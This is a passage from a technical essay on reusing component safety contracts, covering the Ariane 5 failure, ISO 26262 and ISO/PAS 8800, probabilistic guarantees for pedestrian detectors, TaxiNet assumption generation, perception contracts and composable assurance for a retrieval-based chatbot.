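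Suppliers can improve their guesses by analysing a range of vehicles or asking potential customers what they need. But Graydon and Bate argue that people cannot reliably list all the assumptions their software relies on, citing work on simulation models by Spiegel, Reynolds and Brogan. Formal analysis doesn't remove the difficulty, because nobody can prove that a formal model includes everything important about the real world. If the list may be incomplete, satisfying every assumption on it does not show that reuse is safe.

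The sensor reader's contract illustrates this. Suppose a new truck has a tank that is narrow at the bottom, so the lower half of its height holds only 30% of the fuel, and the sensor's signal rises evenly with the height of the float. When the float is halfway up, all three platform assumptions hold, but the formula gives 50% although the tank is only 30% full. Graydon and Bate mention tank geometry as something an integrator might supply to the component, but the formula in their contract has no place for it. They offered the list only as an example. Most engineers would probably think of the tank's shape, but it is much harder to be sure they have thought of everything else.

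Graydon and Bate therefore set three conditions for reusing a component's argument module in a new safety case:

1. The safety requirement that the supplier assumed satisfies one that the integrator has derived from an analysis of the actual system.
2. The documented assumptions hold.
3. Safety analysts find nothing specific to the new context that undermines the evidence.

If any of these fails, the integrator has to supply more evidence of its own. The third condition is the awkward one because, even after checking every documented assumption, an analyst can't be sure of having found all the undocumented ones. Graydon and Bate answer that safety standards already require an analysis of the whole system, and that the search for undocumented assumptions belongs there. That seems right, but it limits how much work reuse can save, and they offer no measurements of the remaining savings.

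### Proofs that start from the list

Graydon and Bate criticise formal methods that reason about contracts as if the assumptions were complete, such as a proof system by Cimatti and Tonetta. *Tool-Supported Safety-Relevant Component Reuse*, a later paper by Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues, applies such methods, using a program called OCRA to check contracts for a wheel loader, a construction vehicle with a large loading arm. The vehicle can travel at 70 km/h, but the arm must not move when the vehicle is going faster than 20 km/h. The component that moves the arm automatically to a set position was developed independently of this vehicle.

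OCRA automatically checks that the components' contracts fit together and jointly deliver the guarantee of the whole. It would find mismatches that people could easily miss in a large system, but not a difference in units that neither contract states. Suppose the arm controller expects speeds in kilometres per hour and a new vehicle reports them in miles per hour. At 30 km/h, the controller would receive a figure of about 19 and leave the arm enabled, but the proof would still succeed.

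Sljivo and colleagues account for this problem in their template for the safety argument. The template has one goal that the breakdown into components is correct, another that the assumptions are true, and a third that the contract is "sufficiently complete". OCRA's result cannot support the third goal, so that goal needs other evidence.

In *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues argue that engineers can judge whether a contract is complete only against a reference point, such as a fault tree. They test this on an aircraft's wheel brakes, which must respond within 10 milliseconds. From the fault tree they derive limits on four delays: 4 milliseconds each for the control unit and the hydraulics, 1 for the emergency mode and 0.1 for communication. These add up to 9.1 milliseconds, within the required 10. But the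 delays also depend on the processor and the compiler, which were not in the fault tree. They had to add these two assumptions from their own knowledge, so a contract that was complete relative to the fault tree would have omitted them, although either can invalidate the timing.

This supports Graydon and Bate, but the proofs are still useful. A proof that the stated assumptions fit together is good evidence for the second of Graydon and Bate's three conditions, and an integrator goes wrong only by treating it as evidence for the third. Sljivo and colleagues also propose reducing the problem by putting the most critical checks into a "safety kernel", a simple mechanism separate from the rest of the software, whose contract needs fewer assumptions.

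### The loss of Ariane 5

Graydon and Bate cite the Ariane 5 accident to show the damage an unrecorded assumption can cause. The European rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at about 370 million dollars and a year's delay.

The fault lay in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its design, and especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), one function in this software aligned the instruments before launch and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this meant that if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the crew could restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different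 launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

During the flight, the function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value exceeded that limit. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed the same way a moment earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

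The unrecorded assumption was that this value would stay small. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error of this kind and protected four of them. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true for Ariane 4. But the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no justification for the decision in the source code, and concluded that the mass of documentation had effectively hidden it from outside reviewers.

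The unit's specification did not state the resulting limit on its use, so an Ariane 5 engineer could not check the new flight path against it. The partners had also agreed to leave that flight path out of the specification, so the supplier could not make the comparison either. Discharging the assumption would have required both pieces of information in the same place.

In Graydon and Bate's terms, the project qualified the component type but neglected the instance. The supplier tested its unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required, but never with Ariane 5's flight path. The project used simulated units in its whole-flight tests, partly because it considered the real ones already fully qualified. The board concluded that the supplier could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals.

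The accident supports Graydon and Bate's conclusion better than it supports their claim that people can't list their assumptions. The engineers had identified this assumption but failed to pass it on to people who could check it. Graydon and Bate's second condition would not have stopped the reuse, since the specification declared no limit to check. The third might have, if an analyst had asked how the new flight path differed from the old one.

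### Would a written contract have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call the accident a "reuse specification error". They argue that the code should have carried an explicit precondition, a test that an input must pass before a routine accepts it. Their precondition set a maximum for the horizontal value. They wrote that any competent review team would then have checked every use of the routine against this limit, and they thought this would probably have prevented the crash.

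Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts almost every step. The engineers thought the overflow improbable, so they might never have written the precondition. Even the version Jézéquel and Meyer wrote with hindsight is wrong. It tests a number that is already an integer, but the failure occurred during the conversion to an integer. It would also accept a negative number of any size. A reviewer at the supplier could not have evaluated even a correct precondition without the flight path. Garlington thinks testing the whole system would have been a more reliable safeguard.

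Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the programming language used in the inertial unit, objected that almost any additional care would have prevented this crash, so the crash is weak evidence for any one method. Jézéquel replied in the same discussion that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. He thought it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context.

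Le Lann argues in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* that the Ariane 5 failure was not caused by a software error. The alignment function should not have been running after lift-off, and only an engineer who knew Ariane 5 could have known that. Ariane 5's next two flights succeeded with the function switched off.

Garlington's objection about the missing flight path seems decisive against a precondition that only the supplier's programmers would read, but it has less force against a limit published to the integrator, who had the flight path. The inquiry board believed that declaring the limit would have revealed the mismatch, and wanted to require such declarations for all mission-critical equipment. It also recommended searching the flight software for implicit assumptions and including flight-path data in specifications and test requirements.

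### Safety elements out of context

Car makers buy many components from suppliers who design for several customers at once. Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a component as a safety element out of context, which means it starts the safety work by assuming what the vehicle will be like and writing those assumptions down. Whoever builds the real vehicle must then validate them.

*Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), a guide from the certification company Intertek, lists what the supplier produces. Assumptions of use describe what the supplier expects of the finished vehicle, such as timing constraints and safety mechanisms elsewhere in it. The supplier of the sensor reader, for example, might assume that the vehicle has a second low-fuel warning that doesn't depend on the same sensor. Assumptions of environment cover things like electrical characteristics and communication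 protocols. The supplier also writes a safety manual on how the car maker should integrate, configure and test the component.

If the real vehicle doesn't match the component's assumptions, the engineers analyse the consequences. According to the engineering company Embitel, they can then accept the mismatch if it doesn't threaten the vehicle's safety goals, change the vehicle's design or safety concept, or change the component. The engineers would face this choice with an LPG truck, because the sensor reader assumes a float-type sensor.

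This procedure would have addressed much of what went wrong on Ariane 5, because it requires the supplier to publish the component's limits and the integrator to compare them with the real system. It is weaker against assumptions that nobody wrote down, because the integrator can't compare those with the system. To find them, the car maker still depends on its own hazard analysis of the vehicle.

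### Extending the practice to AI

Ariane's engineers could find the risky conversions by reading the code. Nobody can do that with a neural network that recognises objects in camera images, because the conditions in which it fails aren't written in any line of code. The supplier has to infer the network's limits from training data and tests, which makes a complete list of assumptions even less likely.

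*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but is not good enough at its task. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI systems in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and concentrates on machine learning.

Hazard analysis stays at the vehicle level, in keeping with Graydon and Bate's view that a component has no hazards of its own. The specification also includes ISO's guidance on defining the input range more precisely when deriving safety requirements for a machine-learning component. In an August 2024 draft, ISO planned to include an example of how to support an assumption in a safety argument, and guidance on demonstrating safety on the hardware that will run the AI. The draft also provided for periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument once vehicles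 are on the road, which could reveal assumptions missed before launch.

However, ISO says in the draft's introduction that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on what makes the remaining risk acceptable. It instead offers principles for building a safety argument for each project. A supplier and a car maker therefore still have to decide for themselves how precisely to describe the inputs a model can handle.

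ISO now lists the 2024 specification as due for revision and has only just begun work on a full international standard. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements that apply to any AI method. Later parts are to set more detailed requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. A separate technical report, which the German standards body DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, has been in preparation since June 2026.

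## A pedestrian detector with a separate guarantee for each driving situation

Car makers usually describe the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work as its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD might include motorways and city streets, by day and by night, in rain but not in snow. A car can check some of these limits as it drives, and hand control back to the driver if it starts to snow. But an ODD written this way specifies only which conditions are allowed, not how often each occurs. Two fleets can both stay within it and still face very different conditions, if one drives mostly on dry afternoons and the other mostly on wet nights.

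If a component sometimes fails, the integrator also needs to know how common each condition is. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes this into the contract. Nobody can prove that a realistic neural network keeps its guarantee G on every input that satisfies the assumption A, so he replaces the usual all-or-nothing condition with a weighted test. If P(i) is the probability of meeting input i within the ODD, the component is acceptable when

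(sum of P(i) over inputs where A and G both hold) / (sum of P(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ AC.

AC is the acceptance criterion. If it is 0.99, the component must behave safely on at least 99% of the permitted inputs, with common inputs counting more than rare ones.

Burton adds that nobody can fully know P for something as complex as driving. Reliability engineers call this kind of distribution an operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that any reliability estimate has to model it explicitly, because reliability depends on how people use the software. Nobody can write down a probability for every possible camera image, but engineers know several conditions that make images harder to interpret, such as rain, fog and darkness, whereas text has no such agreed dimensions.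 If they sort the images by a few of these conditions, they can write the distribution as a short table of probabilities.

### Eight situations, eight guarantees

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, build a contract around such a table. (This is Jessica Kelly, not the Tim Kelly who proposed modular GSN.) They have in mind components that run in "shadow mode", where the car records what the component would have done but doesn't act on it. Their method has five steps:

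1. Choose the dimensions that matter and divide the ODD into situations. With rain (yes or no), wind (high or low) and time (day or night), there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations.
2. Give the component a separate guarantee for each situation, such as how likely it is to detect a pedestrian on a rainy, windy night.
3. Estimate how often each situation occurs.
4. Weight the eight guarantees by these frequencies to get one overall figure.
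5. Update the guarantees and the frequencies as new data arrives.

This contract assumes a probability for each driving situation. These probabilities are estimates and can be inaccurate, whereas an assumption like "the text is English" is either true or false. The method also assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation.

The third step estimates rain, wind and time separately and then multiplies the results, which is correct only if the three are independent. Suppose 20% of a fleet's driving is in rain and 30% is at night. Rainy nights make up 6% of the driving if rain and darkness are independent, but 20% if all the rain falls at night. An integrator can avoid this problem by measuring the share of driving on rainy nights directly.

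### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A recall of 90%, meaning that the detector finds 90% of the people who are there, is much better evidence if it comes from 10,000 people than if it comes from ten. Herd and colleagues record the difference using subjective logic, a way of calculating with probabilities that keeps track of how much evidence lies behind them. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, they are

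belief = r / (r + s + W), disbelief = s / (r + s + W), uncertainty = W / (r + s + W).

W is a constant, here 2, that controls how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. The expected probability is the belief plus the uncertainty multiplied by the base rate, which is the probability one would assume without any evidence, here one half.

In one test, a detector found 5 of the 22 people who appeared in fog at dawn or dusk and missed the other 17. The denominator is 5 + 17 + 2 = 24, so the belief is 5/24 = 0.208, the disbelief is 17/24 = 0.708 and the uncertainty is 2/24 = 0.083. The expected recall is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.25. In ordinary Bayesian terms, there is a 95% probability, given the same evidence, that the true recall is between about 10% and 44%.

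With very little data, the expected probability mostly reflects the base rate. The test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The raw recall is 0%, but the formula gives an expected recall of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.667. Herd and colleagues think this is better than reporting 0% with no uncertainty, and the high uncertainty does show engineers that they need more data. But an integrator who copied the 33% into a safety case without the 0.667 would be relying on a number that came almost entirely from the base rate.

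### What the pooled figure hid

Herd and colleagues first tried their method on a 5,000-cycle simulation in which they set the true failure rate for each of the eight situations. Starting from no evidence, the estimates converged on the true rates but stayed more uncertain for the rarer situations. This test mainly checks the arithmetic, because the program always received the current situation from the simulation.

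They then tested a real detector, YOLOv12, a neural network that finds objects in images. They trained it on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images, and evaluated it on the 10,000 images set aside for validation, sorted by weather and time of day. These are some of their results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
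| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure looks precise but doesn't show the problem in fog. An engineer with the full table might exclude foggy dawns from the operational design domain (ODD), or collect more images of them before deciding.

The detector missed about a third of the people even in clear daylight, but a car using it would not necessarily hit them. The count treats every miss alike, though Herd and colleagues acknowledge that missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian is more serious than missing a distant one who is mostly hidden. Burton makes the related point that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague for a contract until somebody states the distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate.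 The recall figures here would have to be recalculated on those terms before they could support a safety claim.

Herd and colleagues also recombined the separate guarantees into one overall figure and compared it with the pooled one. Both gave an expected recall of 65.32%, because the weights reflected the same mix of images. The recombined figure had 21 times as much uncertainty, and the increase was between 15 and 25 times for bicycles, cars and trucks. So if the mix stays the same, the method mostly provides a more realistic margin of error. It should be more useful when the mix changes, but they did not test that.

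All their results concern a single component. They suggest that the detector's guarantee could be used as evidence for an assumption of the software that plans the car's route, much as one company's guarantee supported another's assumption on DNV's ferry, but they leave this for future work.

### When the car misjudges the weather

A car on the road has to infer which situation it is in. When it is unsure, the method divides each result between the possible situations. If the car estimates an 80% chance of rain and the detector misses someone, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

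To test what happens when the car misidentifies the driving situation, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day results into the records for snowy nights and foggy dawns. Both guarantees became too optimistic. The effect was moderate for snowy nights, where they had plenty of genuine data, but even a few misplaced results made a visible difference for foggy dawns.

Their formula implies that adding misplaced results to a record lowers its uncertainty, because the uncertainty depends only on the number of results. They write that it increases, which would at least give engineers a warning. If 5% of the clear-day results, about 212 people, ended up in the foggy-dawn record, the expected recall there would rise from 25% to 61%, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to about 0.008. An engineer would see a mediocre but apparently well-supported figure for conditions in which the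 detector had found 5 of 22 people. So the integrator also needs evidence about whatever identifies the weather, especially if it uses the same camera as the detector.

### Moving the guarantee to another fleet

Suppose a supplier's detector finds 99% of pedestrians in clear daylight and 90% on rainy nights, and ignore all other conditions. In the supplier's test data, 95% of the pedestrians appeared in clear daylight and 5% on rainy nights, so the overall recall was

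0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 98.55%.

A company that delivers meals in a rainy city installs the detector in its vans. There, 60% of the pedestrians appear in clear daylight and 40% on rainy nights, and the recall is

0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 95.4%.

The share of pedestrians that the detector misses has more than tripled, from 1.45% to 4.6%, although the vans never left the ODD and nobody changed the software. The company could not have predicted this if the supplier had published only the overall detection rate of 98.55%. With a separate figure for each of the two situations, it can quickly calculate the new rate from its own mix of driving, without seeing the test images or telling the supplier where the vans drive.

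The company must weight each situation by its share of pedestrians, not by its share of driving hours. If 40% of its hours fall on rainy nights, but its vans then meet only a quarter as many pedestrians per hour as at other times, rainy nights account for 0.1 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 14%, of the pedestrians, and the overall recall is 97.7%. The two firms must also mean the same thing by "rainy night". People labelled the weather in BDD100K by looking at images, whereas a delivery company might use weather station records, and the two could easily differ for drizzle at dusk.

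Conditions within a situation may also differ in important ways. Suppose that two thirds of the pedestrians in the supplier's rainy-night data were on lit streets, where the detector found 95% of them, and the rest were on unlit roads, where it found 80%. That averages out to the published 90%. If all of the vans' night driving is on unlit roads, their overall recall is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 91.4%. Street lighting would be an unlisted dimension, like the shape of the truck's fuel tank.

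### The price of a full table

Adding more dimensions is the obvious remedy, but each one multiplies the amount of testing. Suppose an engineer wants 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in one situation. About 300 independent trials without a miss are enough, as with the sample of harmful messages for the English-only filter. Six dimensions with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 situations, which together need about 1.2 million trials.

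Even that assumes the detector never misses. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still miss at least one pedestrian in about a quarter of the situations, and each of those situations would need more trials. The trials also have to be independent, so ten people crossing together in one image don't count as ten trials.

The rarer a situation is, the more images engineers have to collect to find enough examples of it. In the BDD100K validation images, 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. At that rate, engineers would have to collect images of about 336,000 people to find 300 in those conditions, nearly 14 times as many as the validation images contain. They could instead create fog on a test track or in a simulator, but would then have to show that the artificial fog resembles real fog.

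Herd and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that a more structured model of the situations could help. For example, engineers might assume that rain lowers recall by the same factor at all times of day, then estimate that factor once and use it everywhere. But they would have to discharge that assumption too, and it may well fail where two conditions make each other worse, as when headlights reflect off a wet road at night.

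### Working backwards from the runway

Engineers can ask which of a component's failures the system can tolerate, instead of measuring how often the component fails in every condition. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu outlined this approach in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018). They split a safety property of the whole system into an assumption about the neural network and a guarantee that the rest of the system is safe if that assumption holds.

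Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, found a way to calculate the assumption. Their example is an experimental system for steering aircraft along airport taxiways. A network called TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate how far the plane is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing, their industrial partner, set the safety limits, which require the plane to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

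The calculation uses a simplified model of the controller and the plane, without the camera or the network. The model groups positions and angles into a few bands and allows the estimates to take any value. Păsăreanu and colleagues first confirmed that the plane stays safe if every estimate is right. A program then worked backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of estimates that could lead to one. All other sequences form the weakest assumption. In the model, the plane is guaranteed to stay safe if and only if the network satisfies this assumption.

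In the coarsest version, there are three bands for position and three for angle, so the network can give nine different answers. Suppose the plane is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centre line and is pointing between about 12 and 35 degrees further right. Three of the nine answers are acceptable:

- The plane is near the centre and pointing right.
- The plane is on the right and pointing straight ahead.
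- The plane is on the right and pointing right.

Only the last is correct, but all three make the controller turn left, which is the only safe move. The network can be wrong about the position or the angle as long as the mistake doesn't change the steering. A test that only counted wrong answers would include these harmless mistakes. Boeing has used these specifications to help decide what to require of the network.

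The assumption stays small enough to use even as the model gets finer. In the coarsest model, it has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and plane together. With 101 bands for position, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709, and the program calculated the assumption in about 80 seconds on a laptop.

This assumption specifies what the network must output when the plane is in a given position. It includes nothing about fog, darkness or any other aspect of the input distribution, and the integrator can derive it before choosing a network. But somebody still has to show that a real network satisfies it, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible because nobody can model the camera and everything that might appear in front of it. Engineers can test the network against the assumption, but choosing the test images again raises the question of how common each condition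 is.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also propose turning the assumption into a monitor that checks the network's answers during operation and aborts the run if they violate the assumption. The monitor has no access to the plane's true position, so it uses a stricter assumption that refers only to the estimates. They verified that the modelled plane never becomes unsafe with this monitor in place. However, using error rates from 11,108 images, they found that the probability of the monitor aborting a run approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

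The monitor works without the true position because, in the model, the plane's starting point and commands determine its movements exactly. A real plane in a crosswind would be less predictable, so the guarantee depends on the plane behaving as modeled as well as on the monitor.

### Contracts fitted to a real network

The weakest assumption takes no account of what any particular network can do. Li, Yang and colleagues point this out in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), and contrast it with perception contracts, which Hsieh, Astorga, Mitra and others have developed for networks that already exist. A perception contract lists, for each true state of the vehicle, the set of readings that the network may give. It has to meet two conditions:

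- Conformance: in the chosen range of environments, the network's reading always falls within the permitted set.
- Correctness: whichever permitted reading the controller receives, the vehicle stays safe.

A larger set makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder. Engineers who know how the controller and the vehicle work can prove correctness. Conformance depends on the network and the weather, so they check it against data.

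With a contract like this, engineers don't have to model everything a camera might see. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the same simplification. It treats each reading as the true value plus an error, so a safety proof needs only a limit on the error. But tests cover only part of the range a contract's assumption allows. According to *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (2023), a neural network's contract therefore holds only with some probability, and engineers have to account for that probability in the claim about the whole system.

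*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) shows what happens when conformance fails in a simulated car that uses a camera to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. The 54 test scenarios combined three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car completed all 54 safely with perfect perception, but only the 9 with clear skies when it used real neural networks. In the other 45, which had varying amounts of fog and rain, it left its lane or hit the car in front.

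Miao and colleagues then used a perception contract in reverse, to compute which true states could have produced a given reading. The car drives as if the most dangerous of those states were the true one. If a reading puts the vehicle ahead 30 metres away, but the true distance could be anything from 20 to 40, the car brakes as if the distance were 20.

This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and added only 2.8% to the driving time. In each of the other 12, Miao and colleagues found that conformance had failed, meaning that the car's list of possible states did not always include the true one. They had learned the list from about 5,000 examples, and on new test data it included the true state 91.2% of the time. The safety proof requires conformance every time, and a car takes many readings in a single drive. If failures were independent, the chance of 50 good readings in a row would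 be only about 1%. Failures probably come in clusters and many do no harm, or the car would not have completed so many scenarios.

### When the light changes

A perception contract does not measure how unsafe the system is when the network breaks it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) does, by estimating the chance of an accident from the network's actual error rates. The paper uses the TaxiNet system and, like Herd and colleagues, treats each condition separately. TaxiNet estimated the plane's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

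Watson and colleagues modelled the plane over two stretches of 20 steps each, starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead with at least 90% probability. In the worst case, its chance of exceeding the limits on position or angle was:

| First stretch, second stretch | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
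| Pooled, pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model mixes bright and dark images at random. It overstates the danger in good light about tenfold and greatly understates it in the dark.

The second and third rows have the same mix of light, but different risks. A plane that starts in the dark may already be off course when it reaches the light. The weighted average that worked for the delivery vans uses only the share of each situation, so it would miss this effect. Although it can describe how often a detector misses people, it can't fully describe a vehicle whose earlier mistakes affect what happens next.

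Watson and colleagues can still calculate an upper limit on the risk if nobody knows the order of the stretches in advance. For k stretches, from a suitable starting position, the limit is 1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ. After five stretches this is 84%, too high to support any safety claim. For bright stretches alone, with a stricter starting condition, the limit is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or about 5% after five. They warn against taking the exact figures too seriously because the model of the plane is so simplified. But the difference suggests that an integrator would gain far more by keeping the plane out of the dark than by refining the calculation. Researchers still use the taxiing task as a test, most recently in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026).

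All these error rates come from images collected earlier, which may come from a different airport than the one where the integrator is working. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, offer a way to check whether the old figures still apply. They first use data from the original environment to build a model with a range for each error rate, and calculate how safe the system is in the worst case within those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates fall within the same ranges. The result is a two-layer guarantee, for example that with 90% confidence the system is safe at least 99% of the time. If the new environment is very different, the confidence falls, which shows the integrator that the old error rates may no longer apply.

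In a simple simulated task, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones. But it calculates a separate confidence for each state of the car, and some states have very little data. Reporting the lowest confidence would be the most cautious approach, but Peper and colleagues prefer the median because a few poorly sampled states can greatly lower the minimum. A median of 90% only means that the confidence is at least 90% in half of the states. The states with little data may include the dangerous ones, since a well-driven vehicle rarely gets close to the edge of the road.

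## A document-search chatbot assembled from separately tested parts

Fog and darkness make images harder to interpret, but there is no agreed list of similar conditions for text. A company that builds a chatbot from parts that other firms have tested may therefore not know which features of its own system could change how those parts behave.

A language model's training data ends at some date and usually leaves out a company's private documents. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes up for this by fetching documents and placing them in the model's prompt. It works roughly like this:

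1. A customer asks an insurer's chatbot whether a policy covers burst pipes.
2. A search program called a retriever finds the passages in the insurer's documents that best match the question.
3. A template combines the passages and the question into one prompt.
4. The language model writes an answer.

Many companies add an input guardrail, which classifies the question as safe or unsafe, and an output guardrail, which does the same for the answer. The insurer might get its retriever, language model and guardrails from three suppliers, each with test results for its own product, and want to combine those results into a safety case for the chatbot.

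### A machine-readable label for every part

Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a way to automate this. Some companies release new models every week or even every day, and Zhao argues that a safety case written by hand cannot keep up. In the proposed Composable Assurance Framework, each part carries a "formal safety assertion", a record with six fields that software can read. One example describes an image classifier:

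| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Robustness to one class of adversarial attack |
| Description | A plain-language explanation of the property |
| Metric | Accuracy under a named attack program at a stated strength |
| Value | 0.85 |
| Evidence | A cryptographic hash of the model; a link to the test log |
| Context | The model's design, the set of test images and the software version |

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file changes. An integrator can use it to confirm that the installed model is the one the supplier tested. The context field records the conditions under which the claim is valid, so it is the part of the record closest to a contract's assumption.

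Software combines the assertions using three kinds of rule:

- Propagation rules work out what happens to an assertion when engineers transform a part. If a data set has a certificate that it contains no personal information, for instance, the model trained on it gets a different assertion, a measured score for how well it resists attempts to discover what was in its training data.
- Aggregation rules combine assertions about several parts that work side by side.
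- Dependency rules make one claim conditional on others. The claim that a chatbot is truthful might be valid only if its data has a certificate of accuracy and its retriever has passed a test.

The result is a loop-free diagram of claims and evidence, much like one in GSN. When engineers change a part, the software rechecks only the assertions that depend on it and reuses stored results for the rest. The avionics companies in IAWG also wanted to limit rechecking, but they traced the dependencies by hand.

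### An imaginary chatbot

Zhao illustrates the framework with a RAG chatbot. Its collection starts with 8,000 documents and a factual accuracy of 0.95. Engineers add 2,000 documents from a less reliable source, with an accuracy of 0.80, and a propagation rule averages the two figures by number of documents:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

The engineers then train the retriever on the larger collection. A script reads the training log and confirms that the error on held-out data stayed below a set limit for the last ten rounds. Without this confirmation, the system would reject any later claim about the retriever's performance.

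After release, a monitoring program checks 1,000 answers for factual errors. The error rate has risen from 2% to 5%, probably because users have begun asking about topics that the documents cover poorly. The safety policy requires a rate below 3%, so the on-call engineers receive an alert. The software also automatically restores the previous version of the chatbot, as it does whenever the rate exceeds 4%.

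Zhao assumed all these figures to show how the steps fit together. In the abstract, Zhao mentions a prototype that blocks releases that break the safety policy, but the case study doesn't include a blocked release, and Zhao doesn't report how many faults the prototype found or how much work it saved. So the case study shows that a computer can carry out the rules, but it doesn't establish whether the results are right.

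The 0.92 figure is right for a document picked at random, but users don't pick documents at random, and a company often adds documents because people are asking about something new. If 60% of the questions lead to the new documents, the accuracy that users experience is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.86. The delivery van example has the same problem with weather.

Reinstating the old version could also be the wrong response. It makes sense if a software update caused the errors, but in Zhao's story the software stayed the same and the users' questions changed. The older version may cover the new topics just as poorly, or worse if it has fewer documents. The guarantee assumed that users would keep asking about the same things, and the monitor detected that the guarantee had failed without identifying this assumption as the cause.

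### When the minimum is the best case

Zhao illustrates aggregation with two models that vote on each input, one with a robustness of 0.8 and the other with 0.6. Zhao suggests that a conservative rule might take the minimum, which gives the pair a robustness of 0.6.

Whether this is conservative depends on what happens when the models disagree. Suppose the system counts a split vote as a failure and is tested on ten attacked images. The first model fails on images 1 and 2, and the second on images 3 to 6. Both models are right only on the last four images, so the pair has a robustness of 0.4.

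In general, if both models have to be right, the result can be anywhere between

0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4 and min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6.

The lower of the two scores is therefore the best possible result under this voting rule. The pair achieves it only if the second model fails on every image the first fails on. If the failures were independent, the result would be 0.48. An integrator who knows only the two scores can safely claim 0.4.

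Zhao says that other voting schemes may need other formulas. But each model's record contains only a single score, and the correct result depends on which inputs each model fails on. Suppliers would have to publish results for individual test inputs, or the integrator would have to test the two models together.

### The field that no rule reads

An engineer could in principle use Zhao's context field to detect a part installed in the wrong environment. They would write a rule that compares the conditions in the field with those in the new system and rejects the assertion if they differ. The paper's rules receive the whole assertion, but none of them makes this comparison. The assertions in the chatbot case study omit the context field.

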